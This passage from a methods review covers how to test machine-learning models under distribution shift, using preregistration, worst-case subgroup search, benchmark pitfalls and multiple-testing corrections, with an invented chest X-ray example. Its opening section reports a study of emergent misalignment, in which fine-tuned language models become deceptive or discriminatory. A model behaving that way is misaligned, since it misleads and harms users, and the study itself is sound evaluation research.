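A recent benchmark shows the same dependence in a measurement many safety researchers use. In emergent misalignment, a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers usually report the share of harmful answers to a small set of questions, often the eight from an early study.

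In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight openly available models on each of 13 data sets. They tested the 104 resulting models on the usual eight questions and on a new collection of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They used the same judges and scoring threshold for both.

The two measures put 21% of pairs of data sets in opposite order. Models trained on insecure code had a harmful-answer rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on a scale where 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible rate. Models trained on incorrect financial advice had a harmful-answer rate of 0.18 on the eight questions, compared with 0.17 for models trained on sycophantic answers, although the sycophantic data changed behaviour more than twice as much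 overall.

The eight questions still measured the overall size of the change fairly well. Across the 104 models, their rates had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average change in behaviour. They were much worse at showing which behaviours had changed, and explained only 28% of the variation in deception. Part of the mismatch may arise because the eight-question rate describes the model after training, while the new scores describe the change from the original model. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once.

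When a researcher measures a shift, the set of prompts is the target distribution. A researcher who runs both sets before deciding which to report can often choose which training data look more dangerous. Registering the prompts in advance removes that choice, but it can't make a poor set of questions representative. For example, a team that registered the eight questions would still have missed the discrimination.

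### What Vaccaro's template requires

Vaccaro turns her catalogue into a form that researchers complete before collecting data. They give the exact model version, the sampling settings and the full text of every prompt, because small changes in wording can alter the model's behaviour. If a provider hosts the model, researchers also record the date of access, since providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. They name the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it, and say how they will treat refusals and malformed answers. If another language model grades the answers, they fix its version and instructions too.

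On the form, researchers also report how many prompts they tried in pilot tests, which models they tested, and whether the results influenced their hypotheses. Vaccaro considers it legitimate to try fifteen prompts before settling on one. Readers still need to know about it, because the researchers may have kept the prompt that happened to produce the expected pattern.

Plans can include decisions that depend on early results, as long as researchers write the rules before seeing those results. In one of her examples, a team plans to add 500 tokens of context (a token is a short piece of text) if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and to switch to harder items from a reserve set if it is above 90%. A hospital team could plan to extend its collection period by a month if it finds fewer than 500 eligible films.

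The part on robustness and generalization is the most relevant to distribution shifts. Researchers who want to show that a finding holds across prompts, models or settings must list all the ones they will test beforehand, state how they will combine the results, and report every result. Vaccaro compares a study that commits to three models and reports all three with a study that tests six and reports only the three that "worked".

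Suppose a finding is pure luck, and each model independently has an even chance of showing it. Three models named in advance will all show it 12.5% of the time. If researchers instead test six models and then choose which three to report, they will be able to report the same three successes 66% of the time.

One objection to prespecification is that, with thousands of defensible specifications, any single one is arbitrary, and fixing it beforehand doesn't make it typical. Vaccaro accepts this and suggests that researchers register a whole set of specifications in advance, along with a rule for combining them, such as taking the average or the worst case. A team interested in new hospitals in general could register all 20 and report the average drop. It could also register the worst of the 20 as its measure, if it corrects for the winner's curse.

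### PREP-Eval and official guidance

Carro and colleagues extend the idea to evaluations of any AI system. They see the same incentives among AI developers as in drug trials. Developers benefit from flattering results, and their published model reports give little information about why they chose some benchmarks and left out others. Carro and colleagues' protocol, PREP-Eval, divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions.

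Evaluators register their plan at the end of the third phase, after they have stated the purpose of the evaluation and what would count as success, chosen and justified their methods, and specified the analysis. They submit the plan, publicly or privately, to an archive that records the date. They then run pilot tests and collect data. At the end of the sixth phase, they file a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

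Under Vaccaro's template, evaluators may run pilots before registration and are asked to report the history of that piloting. Under PREP-Eval, they run the pilot after registration and document any changes it causes. Piloting after registration leaves a fuller record, because readers can compare the plans from before and after the pilot, but it also makes changes to the registered plan more likely.

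PREP-Eval's outline has no task for predicting how the model will fail, so a team measuring a shift would have to add one. The protocol also lacks a record of use. Its creators applied it to five existing studies after the fact and to one hypothetical case. This shows that it can describe an evaluation, but not that it makes the results more accurate. They advise against using it for purely exploratory work, work with very short deadlines, and routine evaluations with settled methods.

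In January 2026 the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also released a draft voluntary guide to automated benchmark evaluations of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, then running the evaluation, and finally analysing and reporting the results.

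*Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guide recommends that before developing or running an evaluation, evaluators state why they are running it and define exactly what they want to measure. They should also document what they expect each benchmark to measure. If they revise the prompts or the scoring as they go, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

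These steps settle which question a team will study, but the team can still influence much of the answer through choices it makes after seeing the results. A hospital team could write "we will measure robustness to new hospitals", follow the guidance on objectives, and still decide which hospital to report after testing all 20.

### A registration for one hospital shift

A complete registration fixes the choices that a statement of purpose leaves open. The one below continues the invented X-ray example. At the home hospital, a fifth of the films come from portable machines, which are used for patients too ill to move. The classifier is right on 83% of films from fixed machines and 68% of films from portable ones, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 83 + 0.2 × 68 = 80%. At Hospital 7, 60% of the films come from portable machines. If the classifier is as accurate on each type of film there as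 at the home hospital, its overall accuracy will be 0.4 × 83 + 0.6 × 68 = 74%.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Pneumonia classifier, version 3. The team has frozen its weights and its decision threshold. |
| Source | Frontal chest X-rays of adults at the home hospital, none of them from the training set. Accuracy: 80%. |
| Target | Frontal chest X-rays of adults at Hospital 7, January to June 2026. |
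| Sampling rule | Put all eligible films in random order, using a published random seed. Take the first film from each patient until there are 500. Skip only files that will not open. |
| Labels | Two radiologists read each film by the home hospital's rules, without seeing the classifier's output. A third settles disagreements. |
| Named property | Share of films from portable machines: 20% at home, 60% at Hospital 7. |
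| Predicted sign and size | Accuracy falls by 6 points, to 74%. |
| Predicted error type | On portable films, at least 60% of the errors are false alarms, in which the classifier reports pneumonia in a patient without it. At home the figure is 75%. |
| Shift expected to do no harm | Hospital 12, which has older patients and a different brand of machine, but also takes 20% of its films on portable machines. Same sampling and labelling rules, 500 films. Predicted drop: zero. |
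| Metric | Accuracy at the home hospital's threshold. Any other metric is exploratory. |
| Decision rule | The prediction holds if accuracy drops by 3 to 10 points at Hospital 7, the error type is as predicted, and accuracy drops by less than 3 points at Hospital 12. Otherwise it fails. The team will report a drop of more than 10 points at Hospital 7 as harm of an unexpected size. |
| Pilot history | Version 2 lost 4 points at Hospital 3 and 1 point at Hospital 15. No version has run on films from Hospitals 7 or 12. The team opened 20 films from each to check the file format and will exclude them. |
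| Deviations | Date and explain each change, and say whether anyone had seen the classifier's results by then. Report the original analysis beside the changed one. If a hospital has fewer than 500 eligible films, add July. |
| Reporting | Publish the results from both hospitals, whatever they are. |

The team derived the size of the drop from home data alone, so the prediction commits the team to a particular explanation. If that explanation is right, the whole prediction has about an 87% chance of holding. If there is no real drop at either hospital, the chance is at most about 5%.

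Hospital 12 tests a rival explanation, that the classifier loses about 6 points at any new hospital, whatever the reason. Under that explanation, Hospital 7 would show the predicted drop 92% of the time, but Hospital 12 would probably show a drop too, so the chance of passing both tests falls to about 5%. Predicted failures therefore help identify a cause, though they can't prove one.

For 12 of their 13 data sets, Domingues and colleagues made a similar comparison by fine-tuning a second copy of each model on the same prompts with harmless answers. These copies showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so neither fine-tuning itself nor the test questions could explain the increase in the first copies.

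A failed prediction would be useful too. If accuracy at Hospital 7 falls by only 1 point, the team learns that portable films matter less there than at the home hospital, perhaps because Hospital 7's staff take better ones. Whether or not the prediction holds, the team gets an unbiased estimate of the drop.

### Objections

A registration can be too vague to constrain the analysis. "Accuracy will fall for older patients at other hospitals" leaves the hospital, the age boundary and the metric open. Even with the hospital fixed, three possible boundaries and three metrics give nine analyses. If the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 37%. It is somewhat lower because they use the same films. One check is to give the plan to two analysts who haven't seen the results and ask whether they would have to reach the same verdict from the same data. Forms with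 specific fields, like Vaccaro's, make gaps easier to notice.

A team could also explore first and write the plan afterwards. It might test the classifier at all 20 hospitals, find that it performs worst at Hospital 7, and then register a drop there as its prediction. The date on a registration proves when the team filed the plan, but not that the team hadn't already run the model. Vaccaro concedes that researchers can lie about their pilot history and about whether they have already collected data. She argues that a written statement makes lying riskier, especially if researchers must also share their raw outputs and code.

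Carro and colleagues offer another safeguard, which is that reviewers who see a public plan can ask for changes that a team couldn't easily make if it had already finished its study. For a hospital shift, a more direct solution is for Hospital 7 to withhold its films until the team has registered its plan. A team can also register a test for a model before its developer releases it.

Researchers might register a good plan and then ignore it. Both protocols allow departures from the plan but ask researchers to explain them. This works only if somebody compares the final report with the plan. Vaccaro wants conferences and journals to have reviewers make this comparison, with questions about how many configurations a team tested and whether it planned its robustness checks. Until they do, registration mainly protects readers who look up the plan themselves.

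Fixed test sets are a partial safeguard, though many machine-learning researchers would call them an adequate one. When someone tests a new model on a WILDS data set with its standard split and metric, other people fixed the source and target before the model existed. The shift is therefore prespecified for that model, and a separate registration would add little.

But even when a test set is fixed, researchers can still choose which test sets, training runs, and subgroups to report. The designers may also have chosen the set because earlier models failed on it, as with WILDS. Vaccaro points out that when a team publishes its code, other researchers can reproduce the reported analysis but still can't see the ones the team tried and dropped.

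The economist John Horton and his colleagues have questioned whether preregistration makes sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone who doubts the result can run another. Vaccaro replies that the cheaper an experiment is, the more easily researchers can repeat it until they get the answer they want. She compares such experiments to meta-analyses, which combine published studies. Meta-analyses also cost almost nothing to repeat, yet registering them is now widely endorsed because so much depends on which studies and outcomes the analyst includes. Her reply is convincing where readers see only the final result, but less so where many independent teams rerun the experiment under conditions of their own choosing and publish everything.

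Planning also takes work, but Carro and colleagues argue that the team would have to do most of it later anyway. They add that doing it early can reveal problems, such as a sample that is too small, before anyone pays for labels.

Both protocols allow unplanned analyses if researchers label them as exploratory, which partly answers the last worry, that plans discourage discovery. Researchers can still report a surprising failure and make it the subject of the next registration. However, registration doesn't help them find such surprises, because they can only register shifts they have already thought of.

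## The case for searching for the shifts that break a model

A team can register only the shifts it has thought of, but some of the worst failures come from shifts nobody anticipated. Zech and colleagues learned that one department stored its films with inverted colours only because they looked through the images by hand.

Suppose a company sells the chest X-ray classifier to 200 hospitals. At 198 of them it works as well as it does at its home hospital. The other two store their films with inverted colours, and its accuracy there falls by 40 points. The average drop across all 200 is 0.4 points, which most buyers would accept. If the company registers a random sample of 20 hospitals and tests the classifier at each, it has an 81% chance of missing both hospitals where the classifier fails. An engineer who tried to break the classifier by cropping, rotating and inverting films from the home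 hospital could find the problem in an afternoon.

The average is irrelevant to patients at those two hospitals. It may also be irrelevant to a regulator, since one severe failure can be enough reason to restrict a product.

Testing at more hospitals is also slow and expensive. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, add that collecting new test data is sometimes impossible. For example, a lender can't ethically force customers to change their spending habits to see how its model responds. And if a team can't say how its test hospitals differ from each other, it can't infer much about the next hospital from good results at all of them. Subbaswamy and colleagues propose searching the data a team already has for the conditions under which its model does worst. A reviewer at an agency such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which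 funded the work, could then put those conditions in a warning label.

### Worst-case subsampling

A search needs limits, because a team that is free to pick any films can pick the ones the classifier misread and report an accuracy of zero. Subbaswamy and colleagues limit which properties of a patient the search may use. The user first sorts the variables into three sets, which split the joint distribution into three factors:

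P(V | W, Z) · P(W | Z) · P(Z)

Z holds the immutable variables, whose distribution must stay fixed. W holds the mutable variables, whose distribution given Z may change. V holds everything else. The search may replace only the middle factor, P(W | Z).

The user also chooses a proportion of the patients, such as a third. The method then looks for the third with the highest average loss, under two rules. It may select patients only by their values of W and Z, and the selected patients must have the same distribution of Z as the whole sample. In symbols, with 1 − α for the proportion,

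worst-case risk = max over h of E[h(W, Z) · μ(W, Z)] / (1 − α), subject to E[h(W, Z) | Z] = 1 − α

where h is the share of patients with given values of W and Z that the search selects, and μ is the average loss among such patients.

At the home hospital from the registration, the classifier is right on 83% of fixed-machine films and 68% of portable ones. If machine type is the only mutable variable and there are no immutable variables, the worst subsample includes the portable films first, then fills any remaining places with fixed-machine films.

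| Share of home films kept | Portable films among them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 40% | 77% |
| 33% | 60% | 74% |
| 20% | 100% | 68% |
| 10% | 100% | 68% |

The worst third has the same mix of machines as Hospital 7, and the same predicted accuracy. Accuracy never falls below 68%, because the search can select films only by type of machine. If it could also select them by whether the classifier misread them, the worst fifth would consist entirely of errors.

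Immutable variables keep the search from changing more than the team intended. Patients who need a portable machine are sicker, so a subsample with more portable films will probably also contain more pneumonia cases. A team that wants to change only the mix of machines can make pneumonia immutable. The search must then keep a third of the patients with pneumonia and a third of those without.

With two types of machine, the team can estimate μ by taking two averages. When each patient has many measurements, the team needs a second machine-learning model to predict the loss. The winner's curse could then return, because patients with unlucky errors would look like members of a bad group. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore divide the patients into several parts. For each part, they use the other parts to decide who belongs to the worst subsample, then score those patients by their actual losses,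 so chance errors on a patient can't affect whether that patient is selected. They prove that the estimate converges on the true worst-case risk at the usual statistical rate, given some conditions on the second model. Very small subsamples still need a lot of data, and the method may underestimate their risk because the second model can smooth out high losses in rare groups.

One trial of the method used a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in emergency patients. The model relies partly on which laboratory tests doctors order, and this varies between hospitals. The search therefore let test orders vary while holding demographics and disease status fixed. It covered 10,000 patients from one hospital, 11% of whom got the test. Among the 39% of patients the search identified as worst for the model, 23% did.

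This helped check the method, because doctors at a second hospital in the same network ordered the test for 23% of a similar group of patients. The model was less accurate there, close to the estimate for the worst 39% and well inside the 95% confidence interval. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one hospital, and the researchers used that hospital's known ordering rate to choose which point on the curve to compare. A worst-case estimate would also be valid if the model had done much better than estimated, so the close match suggests that the ordering habits at the second hospital were nearly the worst possible for this model at that ordering rate.

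The search also gave the researchers information they could put on the model's label. The model did worst where doctors tested widely rather than selectively, because a test order is then a weak sign of who is sick. However, doubling the ordering rate reduced performance only slightly, and the model beat qSOFA, a simple bedside score, on every subsample they examined.

### Parametric robustness sets

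Choosing what proportion of patients to look for can be hard. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) shows this with a simulation in which 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones get a laboratory test. If a team holds disease status fixed and looks for the 20% of patients on whom the model performs worst, the search can select only healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who were not, a pattern that no real hospital would produce.

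They have the team say directly how far each habit may move. For a variable with two values, such as the type of machine, they add a number δ to its log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. At the home hospital, the odds that a film is portable are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. With δ = 1, the odds rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, which makes 40% of films portable. With δ = 2, the share is 65%. Limiting δ to between −2 and 2 defines a set of possible hospitals. The classifier does worst at the one with 65% portable films, where its accuracy is 73.3%. If several variables can change, each gets one or more δs of its own, and the team limits the length of the vector they form.

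The team then has to estimate the loss at hospitals it has no data from. One way is importance sampling, which reweights the source data to resemble the target. To imitate a hospital with 60% portable films, the team would count each portable film three times and each fixed one half a time. For more extreme shifts, a few cases get very large weights and the estimate becomes noisy. Thams and colleagues instead approximate the loss near the source with a quadratic curve:

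loss at δ ≈ loss at source + slope × δ + ½ × curvature × δ²

They prove that both the slope and the curvature can be calculated from the source data as covariances. In the X-ray example, the slope is the covariance between an error and a portable film, which is 2.4 points, and the curvature is 1.44 points. The approximation is best for small shifts. At δ = 1 it gives an error rate of 23.1%, which is correct to the first decimal, but at δ = 2 it gives 27.7%, while the true rate is 26.7%.

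Thams and colleagues compared the two approaches on synthetic photographs of faces. They could generate any number of faces with any mix of attributes, such as baldness or lipstick, so they could measure the true accuracy under any shift. A gender classifier was right on 91.2% of faces from the source. The researchers let 31 δs vary, limited the vector's length to 2, and ran each search on 100 samples.

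Searching with importance sampling gave an estimated accuracy under the worst shift that averaged 82.1%, but the true accuracy under the same shifts was 88.9%. A real drop of 2.3 points therefore looked like a drop of 9.1. With the quadratic curve, the estimate was 86.3% and the true accuracy was 87.4%. Searching with the curve exaggerated the drop much less, and it found a more harmful shift than importance sampling did in 96 of the 100 samples.

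When the researchers used importance sampling only to score the shifts that the quadratic search had found, its estimates were about as good as the quadratic ones. They suspect that its poor results came from using it to search, which favours regions where the estimates are noisiest. This is the winner's curse again, with a continuous range of targets instead of 20 hospitals.

In both methods, the team prespecifies the set of allowed shifts, and the search selects one from that set. The team could preregister the mutable variables, the limits, the sample and the estimator. It would then have no choices left to make after seeing the failures, so the result would be a confirmatory estimate of the worst case in the set.

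### Benchmarks that researchers learn to beat

The usual alternative to searching is a public benchmark, such as WILDS, whose designers fixed the shifts in advance. In one of its data sets, a model learns to recognise animals in images from some wildlife cameras and is tested on images from others. In *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, David, Kundaje and colleagues report a macro F1 of 47.0% without the shift and 31.0% on the new cameras. Macro F1 combines misses and false alarms for each species, then averages over species. In another WILDS data set, a model classifies land use from satellite images, and its accuracy is 55.7% in the Americas and 32.3% in Africa.

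WILDS fixes its training and test sets in advance, so someone testing a new model can't move a camera's images from one to the other to make the drop in performance bigger. But WILDS shares one weakness with a search for shifts that break a model, because its designers selected data sets with large drops.

Researchers have measured progress on distribution shift mainly with WILDS and DomainBed, a similar suite, according to *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The paper also cites several studies in which no specialised training method consistently beat ordinary training on these suites.

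A benchmark's fixed shift is also public, so researchers can design methods for that shift alone. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) documents this for VQA-CP, a benchmark for answering questions about photographs. Models trained on an earlier collection, VQA v2, often guessed from the wording of a question without using the picture. To penalise this, the designers of VQA-CP grouped the earlier questions by their opening words and their answer, then assigned each group at random to training or testing. So if most training questions that start with a certain phrase have the answer "yes", most test questions that start with it have the answer "no".

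Teney and colleagues built a program that answers questions about photographs without using the photographs. It counts how often each answer follows each opening phrase of a question in the training data, inverts those frequencies, and uses them to draw an answer at random. On the test set, it got 83.3% of yes/no questions and 49.3% of number questions right, compared with 72.8% and 31.1% for the best published results they list. It scored 0.02% on all other questions, so its overall score stayed well below those of the best methods.

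They also took an ordinary trained model and replaced its top-ranked answer to every question with its second-ranked one. Its accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 43% to 82%. On questions held out from the training data, where the top-ranked answers were usually right, its accuracy fell from 79% to 44%.

Most of the published methods were less crude, but Teney and colleagues found that almost all of them relied on knowing how the designers had built the test. The benchmark had no official validation set, so many researchers also tuned their models on the test set. That can lead to the same trick unintentionally, since the settings that invert the training answers will score best.

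Third, researchers checked that their methods still worked on ordinary questions by retraining them on VQA v2, which made the damage harder to see. "Yes" and "no" are about equally common in that dataset, so there is little imbalance to invert. Teney and colleagues showed this with a simple method of their own, which beat every published overall score in their comparison. It scored 10.5 points below the ordinary model on held-out questions from its own training data, but only 2.7 points below after retraining on VQA v2.

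Defenders of prespecification can fairly answer that tuning on the test set breaks the rules, and that a team can fix a target in advance without publishing it, as when Hospital 7 withholds its films. Secrecy protects one test of one model, but it is hard to maintain for a benchmark that hundreds of teams use for years. Teney and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks cover several kinds and degrees of shift, so that no single trick works on all of them.

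### OODSelect

Even without tuning, an average over a fixed target can hide a failure in part of it. Researchers have often found that models that are more accurate on the source are also more accurate on the target, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Many took this as a sign that spurious correlations are rare in practice. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that helps a model on the source and hurts it on the target. For instance, a model might learn to recognise an animal partly by the daylight in the training photographs.

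Salaudeen and colleagues suspected that the pattern comes from mixing different kinds of target images. Suppose model A is right on 90% of source images and model B on 80%. On 1,000 target images, both are right on 600 and both are wrong on 100. Only A is right on another 200, and only B on the last 100. A scores 80% and B scores 70%, so A is better on both source and target images. Without the 200 images that only A got right, A scores 75% on the remaining 800 and B scores 87.5%.

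Their method, OODSelect, looks for such a subset with a large population of models. They record which models get which target images right, fix the number of images S, and solve

minimise over s: corr(source accuracy, target accuracy on s), where s contains S images

The researchers apply a standard transformation to the accuracies, then compute the correlation across models. They can't try every subset of tens of thousands of images, so they give each image a weight between 0 and 1, penalize weights that don't sum to S, and improve the weights step by step.

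With only two models, a search like this can succeed by luck whenever each is right on some images that the other gets wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues guard against this by training up to 4,200 models per data set and splitting them at random. They search with 60% of the models, choose the search settings with another 20%, and report the correlation for the held-out 20%. The search therefore targets a weakness of a whole population of models, unlike the adversarial filtering behind the image test set ImageNet-A.

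In the paper's chest X-ray experiment, 1,800 models were trained on four source collections of films to detect whether a film shows any abnormality. The target was a fifth collection of 71,433 films. Across models, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86. On a selected subset of 55,000 films, 77% of the target, the correlation was −0.60 in a plot and −0.46, with a standard error of 0.14, in the detailed results. By either figure, models that did better on the source tended to do worse on the subset as a whole.

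For comparison, they picked random subsets of the same size and subsets of the images that models most often misclassified. The table shows, for each data set, the largest subset on which the search still reached a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Target | Images or texts selected | Correlation on selected subset | On random subset | On most misclassified | Rank correlation on selected subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
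| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 25,000 of 52,823 | −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 | −0.54 | 0.99 | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 | −0.62 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras | 1,500 of 6,122 | −0.40 | 0.90 | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| Everyday photographs | 800 of 2,656 | −0.33 | 0.94 | −0.23 | −0.43 |
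| Sketches | 250 of 3,929 | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Random subsets behave like the full target, so shrinking the test set alone doesn't reverse the pattern. In the wildlife photographs, the images the search left out, such as one of a bobcat in the centre of the frame by daylight, resemble the training data, while the selected ones include half-hidden animals and infrared shots.

The last column uses rank correlation, which a few extreme models can't dominate. Salaudeen and colleagues say their conclusions are the same with this measure. That is true for the X-rays and the comments, but the correlation changes sign for the sketches and the larger set of tumour slides, so a minority of unusual models may be responsible for those two results.

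The comparison with misclassified images also doesn't rule out mislabelling as part of the explanation for what the search finds. Salaudeen and colleagues report that the correlation on these images is near zero, and conclude that their search finds something other than difficult or mislabelled cases. The correlation is near zero on the smallest subsets, probably because almost every model fails on them and there is little variation left to correlate. But on the 7,500 most misclassified X-rays it is −0.44. Mislabelled X-rays could produce a negative correlation, since a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong.

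The size of a reversed subset can also overstate how many examples contribute to the reversal. In the example with models A and B, the reversed subset holds 80% of the images, but only 100 of its 800 images favour B, and the other 700 favour neither model. Similarly, a reversal on 77% of a target is compatible with spurious correlations that affect far fewer films.

The result partly extends to other models. When the researchers searched for shifts with some families of neural networks and tested others, the correlation for X-rays was weaker but still negative. For vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text and were not trained on these particular tasks, the correlation on the selected images was strongly positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. The researchers warn against calling these models robust, because their training data may have included both the source and target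 distributions, or neither.

The split holds out models but not images, so the reported correlation comes from the same 55,000 films that the search selected. Testing the finding on new films would require a rule for deciding which ones belong to the subset, and a list of selected films doesn't provide one. According to the paper's labels, an uncommon group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs appears on 68% of selected films, but it also appears on 61% of all films in the target, so it hardly distinguishes the selected films from the target as a whole. For ordinary photographs, the researchers asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart and got phrases such as "extreme weather conditions", but they judged the descriptions inconsistent.

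OODSelect also doesn't estimate a shift effect. Its objective is a correlation across models, which can be strongly negative on images that every model handles fairly well. On the tumour slides, all the models stayed above chance on the selected subset. The correlation is still useful to a buyer, who might otherwise choose the model with the highest source accuracy and get a worse one for many patients. Salaudeen and colleagues claim only that mixing can create the positive pattern in the conference abstract, but in the full paper they claim that it often does.

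### What a search can establish

To show that a harmful shift exists, a team needs only one real example, however long it searched. For the face classifier, even the poorer search found shifts that did lower accuracy, although it overstated the drop by a factor of four. To report the size of the drop, the team needs fresh data or an estimator that accounts for the search.

A search over a stated set can also support a bound, such as "accuracy is at least 73.3% at any hospital where up to 65% of films are portable". Such a bound is more useful than a prespecified test at Hospital 7 in that it covers many hospitals at once. However, the result depends largely on the limits of the set. Thams and colleagues found an average drop of 3.8 points when they limited the length of the vector to 2, and 23 points when they raised the limit to 8. A team that widens the limits until the drop looks alarming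 is choosing its result, which the stated set was supposed to prevent. It should either fix the limits beforehand or publish the whole curve, as Subbaswamy and colleagues do.

The bound also fails for shifts outside the set. It assumes that the classifier is as accurate on each type of film at other hospitals as at the original one, which wouldn't be true at a hospital with inverted films. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that data from an emergency department can't show how a model will perform in intensive care, because some events in intensive care never occur in an emergency department. Thams and colleagues warn that a worst-case figure can give false confidence if the set leaves out changes that matter in practice.

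This weakens the argument from unforeseen shifts, at least for these two methods, because somebody still has to list the variables that may change, just as somebody has to write a registration. An open-ended search, like the engineer's attempts to break the classifier, can turn up failures that nobody listed, but it gives no bound. Finding nothing is reassuring only to the extent that the engineer tried hard and had good ideas.

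Neither kind of search measures a typical effect. Thams and colleagues compared a shift that their search had found with 400 random shifts of the same size, and the classifier was more accurate under every random shift.

A regulator usually needs to know how common a failure is as well as how bad it can get. The engineer who inverts a film learns that the classifier loses 40 points on inverted films, but not how many hospitals store them that way. The company would have to ask the hospitals to find that out.

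## The case for choosing freely and correcting or confirming afterwards

A team that has tested its classifier at all 20 hospitals knows more than a team that tested it at one. Some researchers conclude that looking at the results before choosing a hospital does no harm, as long as the inference accounts for it. On this view, the mistake is to report the worst of 20 hospitals as if the team had tested no others. The team can still search all 20 and avoid this mistake by requiring stronger evidence from every hospital or by retesting the worst-looking one on films that weren't used to choose it.

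### Demanding more from each test

The simplest way to demand stronger evidence from each test is the Bonferroni correction. If a team runs 20 tests, the chance of at least one false positive is at most the sum of the 20 separate chances. The team can therefore keep this chance to at most 5% by running each test at a significance level of 5% / 20, or 0.25%. In a two-sided test on 500 films, this raises the smallest significant drop from 1.96 standard errors to 3.02, or from 3.5 points to 5.4.

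The team can also put the same margin of 5.4 points on either side of each hospital's measured drop. The chance that all 20 intervals contain their true values is then at least 95%, so the team can pick any hospital, for any reason, and still rely on its interval. If the worst hospital has a measured drop of 6 points, its interval runs from 0.6 to 11.4 points. The worst hospital's measured drop is still too large on average, because of the winner's curse.

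The correction requires the team to know how many tests it ran, and each test must be valid on its own. The tests don't have to be independent. When they are, as with 20 separate hospitals, the correction is barely stricter than necessary, because the chance of at least one false positive is 4.9%, just under the 5% limit. It is more overly strict when the tests overlap, as with several age boundaries tried on the same films, because it adds up the tests' chances of a false positive even though one fluke can affect several of them.

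A team that only wants a list of suspect hospitals may accept a few wrong entries. It can then control the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong entries on the list, usually with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The team computes a p-value for each hospital (the chance of a gap at least that large if there is no true effect) and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the first with 1/20 of 5%, the second with 2/20 of 5%, and so on, then flags every hospital up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. Suppose five hospitals each show a drop of 4.5 points and the rest show little. Each of the five has a p-value of 1.2%, just under 5/20 of 5%, so the procedure flags all five, while Bonferroni flags none.

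This guarantee holds when the tests are independent or when they depend on each other in certain positive ways. It applies to the whole list, so it no longer holds if a team publishes only the most striking entry.

### Bounds for every subgroup at once

Subgroups are harder to handle than hospitals because there can be thousands of them and they overlap. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) computes a margin that holds for every group in a large collection at once. A group's disparity is its average loss minus a reference value, such as the whole population's average loss. If the population is the source and its average loss is the reference, the disparity is the effect of shifting to that group.

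Their method uses the bootstrap, which imitates the luck of sampling by drawing new samples from the data at hand:

1. Draw a sample of the same size from the audit data, with replacement, so that some films appear twice and others not at all.
2. For every group, measure how far its disparity in the new sample lies from its disparity in the original data. Divide this by the deviation to expect in a group of that size.
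3. Record the largest of these scaled deviations.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times, and let t* be the value that 95% of the recorded maxima stay below.

In the version they recommend, each group above a minimum size then gets the bound

lower bound on disparity = measured disparity − t* · σ / √P(G)

where σ is the standard deviation of the loss and P(G) is the group's share of the data. Since t* allows for the largest deviation in the whole collection, it also allows for the deviation in whichever group the auditor picks. When groups overlap, their deviations move together and t* grows less than a Bonferroni margin would.

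Cherian and Candès applied this to prediction intervals that were supposed to contain the true answer 90% of the time. The input was a number between 0 and 5, and they checked the intervals on 1,275 ranges of input values. From 4,000 observations, they could say with 95% confidence that the intervals contained the true answer at least 80.2% of the time in every range of length 1.

They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to flag harm, since a false alarm about a group does less harm than a false assurance. They audited COMPAS, a program that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend, on records of 6,781 people, looking for groups whose rate of false "high-risk" labels was more than 5 points above the average. Earlier work had found such a gap for African-American defendants. The audit found the gap mainly among the younger ones, and it also flagged nearly every other group under 25.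 *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) keeps the same procedure but changes the test for each group. In its simulations, with 1,000 observations in 26 groups, one of its tests had more power than a t-test, especially when the losses were skewed.

The bounds require an audit sample drawn independently from one population, with no training data in it. The loss must be bounded, as it is when an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, and the collection of groups can't be too complex. Age ranges qualify, as do boxes that combine several ranges. The guarantee is exact only for large samples. In simulations with a target of 90%, all the bounds held in 81% to 87% of trials with 100 to 400 observations, and in 88% to 91% of trials with 1,600.

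A team that allowed for every age range in this way could move its boundary from 70 to 68 after seeing the errors, and its bound would still hold. It would also see that its evidence for a drop was weak, because the redrawn group in the earlier example had 115 patients and a drop of 5.2 points, only 1.4 standard errors even before any correction.

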